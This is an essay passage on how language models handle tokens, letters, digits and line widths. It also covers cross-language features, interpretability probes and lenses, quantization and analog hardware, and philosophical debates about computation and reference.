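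A model can learn the letters in its tokens from text. Uzan and Pinter (2025), in *CharBench*, cite the suggestion that models pick up spelling because tokenizers split related strings differently. For example, a hyphen or a typing error in "crookedly" may produce smaller pieces that reveal some of its letters. *Spelling-out is not Straightforward* (2025) tested whether models could spell single tokens. Llama 3 8B got 94 per cent entirely right, and an open model called Amber got 59 per cent. All the models did well on the first letter and worse on later ones.

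Using the letters is harder. Uzan and Pinter tested seven models from the generation of GPT-4o on strings of four to ten characters:

| Task | Average of seven models (%) | GPT-4o (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Count a given letter | 77 | 89 |
| Count the different letters | 48 | 66 |
| Find a letter's first position | 44 | 65 |
| Find a letter's last position | 32 | 63 |

The number of tokens in a word was barely related to whether models counted a given letter correctly. Its average correlation with correct answers was −0.05, compared with −0.31 for the number of times the letter occurred. When finding a letter, GPT-4o did worse if the letter was in a longer token, but the relationship was weak, with correlations of about −0.25, or about 6 per cent of the variation. All seven models read tokens, so the comparison can't show how well they would do without them.

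Two other studies changed what the model receives. In *Tokenization Constraints in LLMs* (2025), GPT-4o mini counted letters in strings such as "abaa". When the tokenizer merged the letters, all the model's errors were undercounts, and it often missed every target letter. When each letter had its own token, the errors shrank to between one and three letters. *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (2026) kept the tokens but added information about their letters to the vectors in the lookup table. This improved letter counting by 14.8 per cent and a task about letter positions by 5.9 per cent. It didn't help the models write words backwards; when asked to reverse "wheat", they wrote "wheat". So hidden letters cause some of the errors, but a model also needs a procedure for using information about letters.

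Probes can exaggerate how much a model has worked out about spelling. *Character Information in Language Models* (2026) tested for letter counts, but the test at first revealed almost nothing about the models, because long words tend to contain more repeated letters. Word length alone predicted the count 44 per cent of the time, compared with 31 per cent for always guessing the most common count. After the researchers removed such shortcuts, 14 of 16 models showed more information about the count than the word's set of letters would give.

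Models that reason before answering can do very well on these tasks. *SyntaxBench* (2026) tested gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI, on counting characters. The model made no errors in 200 answers about random strings. For English text, its average error was 0.07, though individual answers varied more.

The famous examples are less informative. Dataconomy (2025) reported that GPT-5.2 still found only two r's in "strawberry", while GPT-5.5, Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.5 Flash all found three in a single trial on Opper's *How many r are in strawberry?*. This word has been discussed so widely that a model could have learned the answer. The blogger minimaxir (2025) makes a better argument, which is that if language models were fundamentally unable to count letters, all of them should fail.

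### Digits in groups of three

Qwen and early Llama models give each digit its own token, while newer Llama models and OpenAI's open models have a token for every number of up to three digits, according to *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026). Llama 3.1 forms these groups from the left, as *IGC* (2025) describes, whereas people place the comma in 4,829 by counting digits from the right.

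| Number | Llama 3.1 | Grouped from the right |
|---|---|---|
| 4829 | 482, 9 | 4, 829 |
| 635 | 635 | 635 |
| Their sum, 5464 | 546, 4 | 5, 464 |

To add 4829 and 635 with digits grouped from the right, a model could add 829 and 635 to get 1,464, keep 464 and carry 1 to the 4. Llama splits 4829 into 482 and 9, so it has to add the 9 to the last digit of 635, and then add 482, 63 and the carried 1 to get 546. The model also has to account for how many digits follow a token, because "482" stands for 4,820 in 4829 and for 482,000 in 482900.

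*Value-Aware Numerical Representations* summarises earlier experiments in which models did better at arithmetic when their tokens grouped digits from the right or held single digits. *AI-rithmetic* (2026) found that most of GPT-5's mistakes came from misaligning the digits of the two numbers. These errors seemed to get worse when tokens held different numbers of digits, yet models with single-digit tokens made more of them overall. Grouping therefore affects which mistakes a model makes, but models struggle to keep long numbers aligned even without it.

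### From pieces to words

Most questions about the world don't depend on letters, but they do require a model to reassemble words from their pieces, since neither "ook" nor "edly" means anything like "crookedly". *From Tokens to Words* (2024) describes how early layers combine neighbouring tokens into a representation of the whole word, which researchers call detokenization. It compares the result to an inner lexicon, although this lexicon isn't a simple list, since several vectors can combine to represent a word and a model may retrieve the same word in more than one layer.

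An earlier study that *From Tokens to Words* cites found that when a model reaches the last token of a multi-token word, its activations lose information about the preceding tokens. This doesn't happen with single-token words. We would expect this difference if the model replaces the pieces of a word with a representation of the whole word.

A model can answer questions almost as well when familiar text is split into different tokens from those it saw in training. *Broken Tokens?* (2025) tested this on Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct by splitting Chinese text into single characters. The model's score fell from 77.8 to 74.2 on a test of general knowledge and from 78.8 to 76.8 on maths problems. Chinese is a favourable case, because single Chinese characters, unlike single English letters, often have meanings of their own.

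### A running count of characters

Emails, source code and scanned articles often break their lines at a fixed width. To predict such a break, a model needs the number of characters already in the line, the maximum width and the length of the next word. None of these is explicit in the tokens. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) worked out how Claude 3.5 Haiku makes this prediction. This is the line-breaking study Scott Alexander used as his example.

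Suppose a line can hold at most 50 characters and already has 42. If the next word is "tin", the word and the space before it bring the line to 46, so it fits. "Aluminum" would bring the line to 51, so the model should predict a line break. When the researchers wrapped ordinary prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters, Claude usually matched the width by the third line.

The vectors in Claude's lookup table reflect the length of each token. Attention heads in the first layer use these lengths to roughly estimate how many characters have appeared since the last line break. They multiply the number of tokens since the break by about four, the average number of characters in a token, and adjust the result if nearby tokens are unusually long or short. For eleven tokens, the estimate would be 44 characters, or closer to 42 if a few of them were short. Five heads in the first layer together give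 a good estimate (an R² of 0.93), and heads in the second layer improve it slightly.

Other attention heads compare this count with the width of earlier lines. They rotate the curve of possible counts so that each count lines up with a slightly larger width, which makes the match strongest shortly before the end of a line. One head responds similarly to 5 and 17 remaining characters, but several heads with different offsets can together distinguish the two. Claude then combines the remaining space with the length of the predicted next word.

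To test whether Claude uses its character count, Gurnee and colleagues replaced the activations for a count of 42 characters with average activations for other counts. Claude's prediction of a line break changed accordingly. Deleting the count increased the loss substantially only where the next token was a line break, so the deletion did not damage the model's predictions in general.

A cue that Claude learned from code can disrupt this mechanism in other text. In files that record changes to computer code, the characters "@@" can mark a new place from which to count. When the researchers inserted "@@" into the example about aluminium, without making the line longer, some attention heads attended to it as well as to the previous line break, and Claude no longer reliably predicted the next line break. Most of the 180 character pairs they tried had a smaller effect.

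*Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) reports that deleting a similar curve barely affected line breaking at the usual widths but increased errors on wider lines. A model may therefore have more than one way to judge when a line is full.

Bender and Koller could accept all of this evidence, because a character count is a fact about text. But the evidence refutes the simpler idea that a model can use only the information explicit in its tokens.

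### One question in three languages

"Small", "petit" and "小" share no tokens. If a model's middle layers worked only with tokens, the same question in English, French and Chinese should lead to three separate computations.

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the opposite of "small" in all three languages and traced the features that led to its answers. They found shared features for smallness, opposites and largeness, and separate features for each language. Of the 27 features in the groups they called multilingual, 20 were active in all three cases, but only 10 influenced the answer enough to appear in all three simplified diagrams of the computation.

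The researchers then changed one part of the computation at a time. When they replaced the features for opposites with features for synonyms taken from an English sentence, Claude gave a synonym of "small" in whichever language the question used. When they replaced the features for "small" with features for "hot", Claude gave the opposite of "hot" in each language. Replacing the features that identify the language changed the language of the answer but not its meaning. The synonym features had to be about four times as active as usual before they changed the answer, so they are probably only part of the mechanism.

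A single question might be unusual, so the researchers also compared paragraphs on many subjects with their translations. They measured

overlap = (features active in both texts) / (features active in either text)

"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" measured how many active features a paragraph and its translation share. If 100 features are active in at least one of the two texts and 30 of them are active in both, the overlap is 0.3. Unrelated paragraphs served as a baseline. The first and last layers mostly had features specific to one language, while the middle layers had more features shared across languages. Claude 3.5 Haiku also shared more features than a smaller model, especially between languages with different scripts.

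English still has a special position. The features for "large" act more directly on the English word than on its French or Chinese equivalents, which depend more on language-specific features. Some researchers go further and conclude that models favour English representations, while others think the representations are multilingual but lie closest to English.

Models don't need a large amount of English to form representations shared across languages. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) trained models on different mixtures of languages to test whether apparently shared concepts are just English, used as a bridge because it is so common in the training data. Shared representations appeared even without English or any other dominant language. Having seen so much English may still explain a model's bias toward it.

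These features are more abstract than tokens. But like the circle of months, they could still come from word statistics, because words for "small" occur in similar contexts in many languages.

### How much of the middle is made of words

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* examines which activations a model can put into words. Its title refers to a theory of consciousness, but the paper takes no position on whether models have experiences.

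The researchers measured how a small change in an activation affects what the model is likely to write, now or later. For each layer ℓ, they computed

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t

where h_ℓ,t is the activation vector at position t, and h_final,t′ is the vector in the last layer at the same or a later position. Each entry of J_ℓ gives the effect of one number in the first vector on one number in the second, averaged over many positions in 1,000 texts. Multiplying an activation by J_ℓ and then by the unembedding matrix gives a score for every token. The researchers call this method the Jacobian lens. The highest-scoring tokens are the words that the activation generally makes the model more likely to write.

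Claude Sonnet 4.5 completes the sentence "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with "8". The lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers replaced the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant", the answer changed to "6". Similar replacements produced the expected answer in 70 per cent of 50 such prompts for Sonnet 4.5 and 54 per cent for the smaller Haiku 4.5.

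The lens gave further evidence of a bias towards English. When the model had to give the opposite of "小" ("small") in Chinese, the English word "big" appeared in the middle layers. Replacing the directions for "big" and "bigger" with those for "long" and "longer" changed the answer from the Chinese word for "big" to the Chinese word for "long".

But a small combination of these word directions, typically about 25 at a time, could explain at most 10 per cent of the variance in the activations. The remaining variance can still matter, as two experiments illustrate.

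In one experiment, researchers gave the model a passage in Spanish and replaced its direction for "Spanish" with the one for "French". When they asked it to name the language, its answer was French. When they asked for a famous author in that language, its answer was Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when they asked it to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish.

The other experiment returned to line breaking. While the model continued a passage, it broke the lines in about the right places, but the lens showed no number words. When the researchers asked how long a line was, number words appeared. Replacing numbers in the forties with numbers in the sixties changed the model's answer from "46" to "65" but didn't affect where it broke the lines. A model can therefore use a character count that it hasn't put into a form close to words, and convert it when someone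 asks.

Words seem to matter most when a model has to report something or combine facts. Suppressing the most active word directions reduced performance on multi-step questions to near zero at the highest strength, but left most predictions of ordinary text unchanged. Researchers also split the model's representations of unspoken intermediate answers, such as "China", into a part close to words and a remainder. Changing the part close to words changed the final answer in 61 per cent of 90 questions, although that part typically held only 10 to 15 per cent of the variance. Changing the remainder did so in 28 per cent, and in only 6 per cent when the researchers kept the part close to words fixed.

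The lens can make the activations look more like words than they are. It has one direction for each token, so it can describe a concept only through tokens. When a list of animals began with "shark", for example, the lens also returned "whale", "submarine" and "ocean", which looks more like a region of related ideas than a stored word. The researchers think the lens only approximates the representations the model uses for reasoning.

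### Models without the usual tokens

Some language models read bytes instead of words and word pieces. In ordinary English text, each letter is one byte, so these models receive the spelling directly. *Byte Language Models* (2026) compares them with token models on a test called CUTE. The ranges cover models of different sizes.

| Task | Token models (%) | Byte models (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Spell a word | 51.7–81.8 | 99.8–100 |
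| Spell a random string | 99.0–99.8 | 99.0–100 |
| Check whether a word contains a letter | 67.2–78.6 | 99.2–100 |
| Insert a letter | 17.3–31.5 | 99.2–99.8 |
| Swap letters | 3.2–18.0 | 99.5–100 |

The token models spell random strings almost perfectly but often fail on real words. Common words have long tokens that hide their letters, while a tokenizer usually has to split a random string into short pieces. The token models can therefore spell, but they lack access to the letters in long tokens. Together with the byte models' scores, this is good evidence that tokens cause most of these failures.

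A model's failure to count letters is poor evidence about what it understands. Someone who never learned to read may know a great deal about strawberries and have no idea how many r's the word contains. To blame tokens for a failure to understand lakes, we would need to see byte models answer questions about lakes better than token models do. Bender and Koller's argument that meaning can't be learned from form alone would apply to both kinds of model, since bytes are also form.

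A model can also reason without writing tokens, and ordinary models already do this to some extent while computing a single token. When Claude Opus 4.5 calculated (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the lens showed 21, then 42, then 49 in later and later layers. Writing out steps can replace some of this internal reasoning. Suppressing the word directions in Sonnet 4.5 lowered its performance on school maths problems much less when it wrote out its steps than when it had to answer at once.

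Some experimental models pass a vector from one step of reasoning to the next without turning it into a token. If such a model failed on the same problems as one that writes out its steps, the conversion into tokens would probably not be the cause. If it solved problems that the other model could not, that would show that putting each step into words can make a model's reasoning worse.

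## Whether a model's internal states depend on the observer or the number format

The main reply to the argument from binary encoding is that swapping the labels 0 and 1 throughout a computer changes neither its input nor its answers. By contrast, a model that reads bytes receives different input from one that reads tokens, and it gives different answers about spelling.

The 16-bit format stores 0.15625 as 0 01100 0100000000. If an engineer relabels the lower voltage as 1 and the higher voltage as 0, the same voltages are written 1 10011 1011111111, which means −27.984375 under the usual rule for turning digits into numbers. If she adapts that rule to the new labels, she gets 0.15625 again. She would also have to call every AND gate an OR gate, and vice versa. But every wire keeps the same voltage, every gate switches at the same moment, and the screen still shows "January" after "The lake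 froze in".

The online essay *Pondering computation in the real world* repeats the AND/OR gate argument using a circuit that adds two binary digits and shows the sum on two lamps, whose labels we could swap. One reader answers that the circuit's parts affect each other so that the same switches reliably light the same lamps, whether or not anyone treats them as numbers. By contrast, someone who labels two atoms in a rock 0 and 1, and a later atom 0, has computed the AND herself.

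### Mappings that hold for what could have happened

The philosopher David Chalmers used this difference to answer Putnam in his 1996 essay "Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?" He requires a mapping to hold for the states the system could have been in as well as the states it went through. If a cloud had covered the sun after the first moment, Putnam's stone would have cooled to a temperature its mapping doesn't include. The mapping for the logic gate covers every pair of inputs, including pairs nobody ever applies.

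Chalmers found this requirement still too weak. An object with a clock and a dial could meet it for any computation without inputs, because the clock supplies as many new states as the mapping needs, and the dial supplies a separate run for each starting point. He therefore also requires that the parts of the abstract state correspond to separate parts of the object, and that these parts affect each other as the computation specifies. A chip that runs a language model meets this condition because it keeps the entries of an activation vector in separate memory cells, and a change in one entry affects later ones as the weights prescribe.

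According to Bishop and Nasuto, Gualtiero Piccinini and Marcin Miłkowski hold that computation is a real property of some mechanisms, which depends on how their parts are organised and what each part does in the whole. David Kaplan and Carl Craver add that a good computational model has to map onto the parts of the mechanism it explains. For organisms, Miłkowski argues that natural selection gives parts their functions without any engineer or interpreter.

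Bishop and Nasuto reply that someone must still choose which physical states count as the same, where the system begins and ends, and which physical changes count as steps. Evolution can favour a mechanism that helps an animal survive, but this doesn't give the mechanism a single computational description. Abbott (2019) also complains in *The Bit (and Three Other Abstractions) Define the Borderline* that Piccinini never explains how a mechanism could interact with symbols. Abbott thinks mechanisms don't interact with symbols. For example, a light switch changes a circuit, and people understand the result as "on".

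Someone has to choose a description even in sciences whose results nobody doubts. A hydrologist decides where a lake ends and its river begins, but she then has to measure how much water the lake holds. Similarly, a researcher chooses which layer of a network to edit, but the network determines how the edit affects the output. The AND and OR descriptions of the gate give it different functions, but an intervention depends only on which voltage follows which, and that is the same under both descriptions.

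There is also a middle position. Horsman, Stepney and colleagues (2014), in *When does a physical system compute?*, define computing as using a physical system to predict the outcome of an abstract process. To add 2 and 3, something has to encode the numbers in the machine, let the physics run, and decode the final state. The machine has worked if

|m′ − m_p′| < ε

where m′ is the correct abstract result, m_p′ is the decoded state of the machine, and ε is the error the user can tolerate. This makes computing depend on a user, but Horsman and colleagues argue that the user need not be human or conscious. If they are right, Lerchner can't get from "computation needs a mapmaker" to "computation needs a mind that already has experiences" without a further argument.

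### What a probe adds

A probe is also a mapping from physical states to abstract ones, and a researcher supplies it. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) acknowledges that whether a network implements an algorithm is "always relative to a specific alignment" between the two. How people train and use a network fixes the alignment for its inputs and outputs, but researchers have to find the alignment for its internal states and test it by experiment.

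*Pondering computation* raises the concern that such work assigns meaning to activations by comparing them with inputs the researcher already understands, such as Othello boards. A person imagining a cat with her eyes closed is thinking of a cat even though nobody compares her brain activity with a picture of one. The concern is fair when applied to the labels, since the researcher supplies the word "winter" on a probe, but the tests check whether the activations had a pattern that justified a label.

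Held-out examples rule out mappings like the one for Putnam's stone, which only list past states and don't apply to new ones. Control tasks catch probes that could learn random labels as easily as real ones. Interventions test whether a state affects the model's output. Nanda and colleagues fitted the direction for "mine" in Othello-GPT solely to read the board, but adding it changed the network's moves, an effect the fitting couldn't have built in.

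A complicated enough mapping, though, can pass even tests on new data and interventions. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter et al., 2025) shows that a network can be matched to any causal model under mild conditions, including that every layer keeps different inputs distinct. In experiments on two tasks, learned mappings made even networks with random weights respond to interventions almost exactly as the causal model predicts, including on unseen data. Roughly speaking, a flexible mapping can work out the input from the activations, run the causal model itself, and choose an activation that produces the required output, so the network contributes little more to the computation than Putnam's stone does.

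The paper recommends using only linear mappings where there is reason to expect linear features, and otherwise weighing a mapping's accuracy against its complexity. Physics does not limit how complex a mapping may be, so researchers have some discretion. But a linear mapping can fail, as the first linear probes of Othello-GPT did with the labels "black" and "white". If a method always succeeded on random networks, its success on a trained network would be uninformative.

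Some freedom remains even with linear mappings. Suppose an activation is 3 in texts set in winter and −3 in texts set in summer, and the next weight is 0.5. If an engineer reverses the signs of the activation and the weight, their product is still 1.5 for winter. More generally, for any invertible table of numbers A,

Wh = (WA⁻¹)(Ah)

so she can replace the activations h by Ah and adjust the weights W to match, and the result stays the same. The choice between such versions is a convention, much as the researchers who found a map of the night sky could have turned it upside down. But in every version winter and summer lead to different states, and exchanging those states changes the prediction in the same way.

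Researchers have a similar freedom in naming a pattern of activations. "Winter" and "ski season" may fit the same activations equally well in texts about Europe. A researcher can tell them apart by testing a sentence about skiing in Chile in July, where it is winter, and then one about an indoor slope in summer. Each test leaves fewer names that fit.

### Rounding weights to sixteen values

Relabelling leaves the physical states alone, so it can't show how much a model depends on the way a chip stores its numbers. Engineers change this routinely through quantization, which stores the weights with fewer bits to save memory. In the simplest version, they round each weight w in a group to

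ŵ = s × round(w / s), where s = (largest |w| in the group) / (2^(b−1) − 1)

and b is the number of bits. For 8 bits the divisor in s is 127, and for 4 bits it is 7. Suppose a group contains the weights 0.70, −0.32, 0.18 and 0.04, and the network multiplies them by the activations 2, 1, −1 and 3 and adds up the results.

| | Original | 8-bit | 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| First weight | 0.70 | 0.700 | 0.7 |
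| Second weight | −0.32 | −0.320 | −0.3 |
| Third weight | 0.18 | 0.182 | 0.2 |
| Fourth weight | 0.04 | 0.039 | 0 |
| Output | 1.020 | 1.014 | 0.900 |

Rounding to 8 bits changes the output by about 0.6 per cent, and rounding to 4 bits changes it by about 12 per cent. In the 4-bit version, the errors in the second and third weights cancel, so the whole change comes from the smallest weight, which was rounded to 0. If that weight was part of a circuit that detects a faint pattern, the circuit may no longer work.

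Duan (2026), in *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization*, tested whether features survive this kind of rounding. Duan ran the same text through the original and rounded versions of two models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B, and applied the same sparse autoencoder to both versions of each model. A feature counted as surviving if its activity in the two versions correlated above 0.9. When Duan compared the original model with itself, 100 per cent of features survived, so the method itself doesn't create damage.

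| Bits per weight | Pythia features surviving (%) | Gemma features surviving (%) | Gemma features with correlation below 0.5 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 98.3 | 99.1 | 0 |
| 7 | 86.3 | 81.3 | 0 |
| 6 | 62.4 | 51.3 | 0 |
| 5 | 38.0 | 27.7 | 5.9 |
| 4 | 14.5 | 12.4 | 54.7 |

At 8 bits, almost all features survive. With fewer bits, most become less distinct before they disappear, and those with a weak signal are lost first. In Gemma at 6 bits, 92 per cent of the features in the top quarter by peak activity survived, but only 5 per cent of those in the bottom quarter did. Accuracy at predicting text is a poor measure of this damage. At 7 bits, Gemma predicted text slightly better than before, although nearly a fifth of its features had dropped below the threshold.

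These features seem fragile because a faint signal is easily lost under any disturbance of the weights, not because of the number format itself. Duan also set the smallest 16 to 18 per cent of the weights to zero and left the rest at full precision. Of the features that failed under either this treatment or 6-bit rounding, about 80 to 86 per cent failed under both.

The 4-bit figures are also worse than a user would normally see, because Duan's rounding is crude and the models are small. At 4 bits, Pythia's perplexity (the exponential of its average loss) rose to almost five times its original value. Engineers use gentler methods. Singh and Sajjad (2025), in *Interpreting the Effects of Quantization on LLMs*, examined individual neurons in several models at 4 and 8 bits and found no drastic changes, although the effects varied by model and task.

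### Directions that still work

Duan didn't test whether the surviving features still affect the output. Evidence on this comes from steering, in which researchers add a direction to a model's activations to change how it writes. In *Steering Under Compression*, Bhandari and Wade (2026) computed a direction for positive versus negative sentiment in three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, separately at 16, 8 and 4 bits. Steering with these directions worked at each precision. Across all their experiments, which also included a direction for reasoning length, cosine similarity to the 16-bit directions was 0.989 to 0.998 at 8 bits and 0.945 to 0.990 at 4 bits.

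One of the models, Mistral, meanwhile fell from 54.5 to 36.5 per cent on school maths problems at 4 bits, without any steering. A direction can therefore survive in a model that has become worse at solving problems.

Bhandari and Wade recomputed the directions for each version, so their experiment doesn't show whether a direction found at full precision works after rounding. *One Vector or Many?* (2026) applied steering maps fitted at full precision to quantized models. Rounding moved the average activations by 2 to 3 per cent at 8 bits and by 7 to 11 per cent at 4 bits, but steering still reduced toxic text at both precisions.

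A high cosine similarity sounds more conclusive than it is. Varshney (2026), in *Cosine Similarity Is Not Evidence*, points out that two estimates of the same direction differ anyway if they come from different samples of text. For a direction computed as the difference between two averages, the expected similarity between estimates from two halves of the data is about

1 / (1 + 4/κ), with κ = nρ²/d

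where n is the number of texts of each kind, d the number of activations, and ρ the distance between the two averages in units of the typical spread. Varshney studied the direction that separates harmful from harmless requests in a Qwen model, with n = 89, d = 1,536 and ρ ≈ 61. That gives κ ≈ 218 and an expected similarity of 0.982.

After 4-bit rounding, the direction had a similarity of 0.965 with the original, an angle of about 15 degrees. Directions computed from two halves of the data within the 4-bit model were more similar, at 0.980, so the direction had actually turned. At 8 bits the similarity was 0.9999, and Varshney detected no movement. He also cites a study in which 4-bit models refused requests 12 to 68 percentage points less often, with little loss in output quality, and probes were poor at detecting the change. Probe results from a rounded model may therefore be a bad guide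 to how the model behaves.

Lower numerical precision can also damage a model's knowledge. *Saying, Not Knowing* (2026) reports that heavily quantized small models still write rare words that they can no longer define. Five of the versions it tested, all with at most 4 billion parameters, showed a significant loss of definitions at 4 bits. This is evidence that a model needs enough precision to keep what it has learned, but it doesn't show that the knowledge consists of the number format used to store it.

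### Language models without digits in the multiplication

Some hardware removes binary digits from the central step of the computation. An analog in-memory chip typically stores each weight as the conductance of a memory cell and applies each activation as a voltage. The current through a cell is the product of the two, and the currents from many cells add up on a shared wire:

I = G₁V₁ + G₂V₂ + G₃V₃ + …

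This is the weighted sum a network needs, and the chip gets it without adding any binary digits. Converters still translate between digital numbers and voltages before and after the multiplication. *Robust Parameter-Efficient LLM Adaptation on Analog Hardware* (Li, Wu and Chen, 2026) attributes errors to the converters' limited precision, noisy inputs, and the finite number of conductance levels a cell can hold. The paper's method leaves the original weights of two Llama models on the analog arrays and trains a small set of extra weights to compensate, which improved the models' predictions under noise.

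*Beyond Autoregression* (Feng, Ye and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on a cluster of 16 analog chips and in simulations based on measurements of real chips. Noise especially harms ordinary language models, because each wrong token becomes part of the input for the next. Diffusion language models, which revise a whole passage over several rounds, tolerated 1.4 to 3 times as much noise in the weights as ordinary models did. *Selective KV Cache Protection for Noise-Resilient LLM Inference on Analog Compute-In-Memory Systems* (2026) found that attention is most vulnerable to noise in the first and most recent tokens of a text.

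A language model doesn't need binary digits for most of its arithmetic. This refutes the popular version of the argument, that zeros and ones are the problem, but Lerchner had already extended his version to analog machines. These studies also measure how well the models predict and write, which is only indirect evidence about their representations. A more direct test would take a probe and an intervention from a digital chip, apply them to an analog one, and compare the results.

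### When rounding changes the text

Two 16-bit formats are in common use. FP16 has 10 bits for the fraction, as in the example of 0.15625, while BF16 has 7 and uses the other 3 bits to cover a wider range of numbers. Suppose a model's scores for "January" and "winter" are 12.03 and 12.01. In this range, neighbouring values are 1/128 apart in FP16 and 1/16 apart in BF16. FP16 rounds the scores to 12.031 and 12.008, so "January" still has the higher score. BF16 rounds both to 12, and the program breaks the tie by an arbitrary rule, such as which token comes first in the list.

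Du, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, measured how often the number format changes a model's output. They ran the same models on the same prompts in both formats and always picked the token with the highest score. The two texts differed for 49 to 100 per cent of prompts, depending on the model and task. In a small Llama model, the gap between the top two scores was typically about 0.00001 at the point where the texts diverged, and it was exactly 0 in about half the cases. Where the texts agreed, the typical gap was 5.9.

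After one token changes, the rest of the text can change too, but the two versions often work equally well. A Qwen model wrote identical code in both number formats for only 26 per cent of programming problems, yet for 98 per cent of problems the two programs either both passed the tests or both failed. In maths, 19 per cent of the same model's answers changed from right to wrong or the reverse. Du and colleagues then recomputed only the final scores in 32 bits, and only at near-ties. In the models where this helped most, the share of prompts for which the two formats produced identical text rose by 22 to 36 percentage points.

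A model can produce different texts even when the number format stays the same. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports that output in BF16 varies with the type and number of processors and with how many prompts they handle at once. These settings can change the order in which a chip adds numbers, and therefore how it rounds the results. The variation almost disappeared with 32-bit numbers.

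### Network, encoding and experience

These results give a practical test of whether a pattern belongs to the network or to the number format. It belongs to the network if researchers can change how a chip stores the numbers and still read the same pattern, and editing it still has the same effect. Strong features and many steering directions pass this test at 8 bits, and a good deal still passes at 4. When two words are nearly tied, the encoding partly determines which one the model writes, though the near tie itself comes from the network. Weak features and rare definitions fall in between, since the network learned them but they survive only if the weights are precise enough. Researchers who find a feature at full precision should therefore test it again in the version people use. *From Signal Degradation to Computation Collapse* (2026) describes such work on quantized models as still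 preliminary.

None of this answers Lerchner's claim about experience. Suppose a pattern for winter survives a move from 16 bits to 8, and then to an analog chip. The voltages and currents differ, and only the pattern of causes and effects stays the same. A functionalist would say that this causal pattern is what matters for a mind. Bishop and Nasuto would say that experience depends on what a thing physically is, and that whatever physically different machines share must be abstract, even if the mechanism limits which machines can share it. Both sides predict the same probe scores and the same effects of every edit.

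## Whether matching structure makes a representation about the world

A map can match a place by accident, as a novelist's map of an invented lake might match a real lake. Suppose researchers find a perfect map of a city in a model's activations, and the map survives every change of number format. Something besides the match would still have to make it a map of that city.

### Newman's objection to Russell

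This problem predates language models. In 1927 Bertrand Russell argued that we can infer only the structure of the world beyond our perceptions. For example, when we hear notes of different pitches, we can infer that their causes form a series that corresponds to pitch, but not what those causes are like in themselves. The mathematician Max Newman replied in *Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"* (1928) that, if so, we would know almost nothing about the world.

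Newman first defines what it means for two sets to have the same structure. A set A with a relation R has the same structure as a set B with a relation S if we can pair off their members so that two members of A stand in R exactly when their partners in B stand in S. In his example, we draw a dot for each person in a group and a line between every two who know each other. The drawing has the same structure as the group, even though dots are nothing like people.

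A map without names that shows four squares joined in a ring by four streets fits equally well any city whose main squares are joined that way. More detail would help single out one city, because a map with a thousand junctions and exact distances would be unlikely to fit two real cities.

But Newman argued more generally that we can find a relation that gives any collection any structure, as long as the collection has the right number of members. Suppose the squares W, X, Y and Z in a third city lie in a line, with streets from W to X, X to Y and Y to Z. The ring doesn't match these streets, but it does match the relation "joined by a street, or both dead ends", which also links W and Z because they are the only squares with just one street. Adding detail to the structure doesn't avoid this problem, because we can always define another relation that fits. So if we know only that some relation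 gives the world a certain structure, all we know about the world is how many things it contains.

Russell could insist on real relations, not ones made up by listing pairs. Newman answers that we can create a real relation just by naming things. If we call four events a, α, β and γ, the relation "has a name from a different alphabet" links a to each of the others and links no other pair, and it isn't just a list of pairs. Russell would then have to say that some relations are more important than others, but someone who knows only structure can't tell which ones are important. Newman concludes that we must know at least one relation directly, such as closeness in space and time between events.

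*Newman's Objection is Dead; Long Live Newman's Objection!* distinguishes two readings of the argument. The first is that knowing the world's structure amounts to knowing how many things there are, as in the third city. The second is that we know how things are related but not which things they are, as with the two cities whose squares form a ring.

Researchers who study language models are better off than Russell because they can measure both the angles between stars and the distances between activations. They can therefore say which two relations match and test the match on stars they left out. Those findings survive Newman's objection, but they don't show that the activations are about the sky, because the same activations match countless other things under other relations. Coelho Mollo and Millière allow a possible exception for words such as "and" and "or", whose meaning may consist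 entirely of how they relate to other expressions.

### Meaning as a role among other concepts

One reply is that meaning doesn't depend on reference. Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, argue that a concept gets its meaning from its relations to other concepts. Nobody has seen or touched a prime number, but a person who understands "prime" knows how it relates to "number", "divide" and "remainder", and could have learned all of this from a book. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) adds "justice" and "quark" as examples of concepts that people don't ground directly in perception.

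Expressions can also differ in meaning while referring to the same thing, as "the morning star" and "the evening star" both refer to Venus, and a word like "unicorn" can have a meaning without referring to anything that exists. If meaning is a matter of role, we can't tell whether a model has it from the model's design, its training data or its training task, such as predicting tokens. Piantadosi and Hill conclude that we have to examine how the model's internal states relate to each other.

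Newman's problem arises again here. Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that indefinitely many networks of concepts are coherent, and something has to determine which of them suits our world. A long, consistent guidebook to an invented city would give "harbour" and "market" all the right relations to each other. Piantadosi and Hill can accept this because they treat reference as a separate matter. They would attribute meanings to a text-only model without attributing reference to it, so their view doesn't explain what makes a map represent one city rather than another.

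### Reference through a chain of speakers

Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, draw on externalism, the view that what a word refers to depends partly on facts outside the speaker's head. In an example adapted from their paper, Lucy picks up the name "Peano" from people who use it for the mathematician. She has never had any contact with him, and her only belief about him is false. She still refers to him when she uses the name, because other people's use of it leads back to him. The text a model is trained on also comes from people who used words to refer to things. Mandelkern and Linzen argue that this history may be enough for the model's words to refer as well.

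Suppose two cities happen to have the same streets with the same names, and their guidebooks match word for word. Two models, each trained on one city's guidebooks, would end up with identical weights. If a text's history fixes what its words refer to, "Market Square" would still refer to a different place in each model's output. No probe of the models could find this difference, because it depends on who wrote the guidebooks and where they lived.

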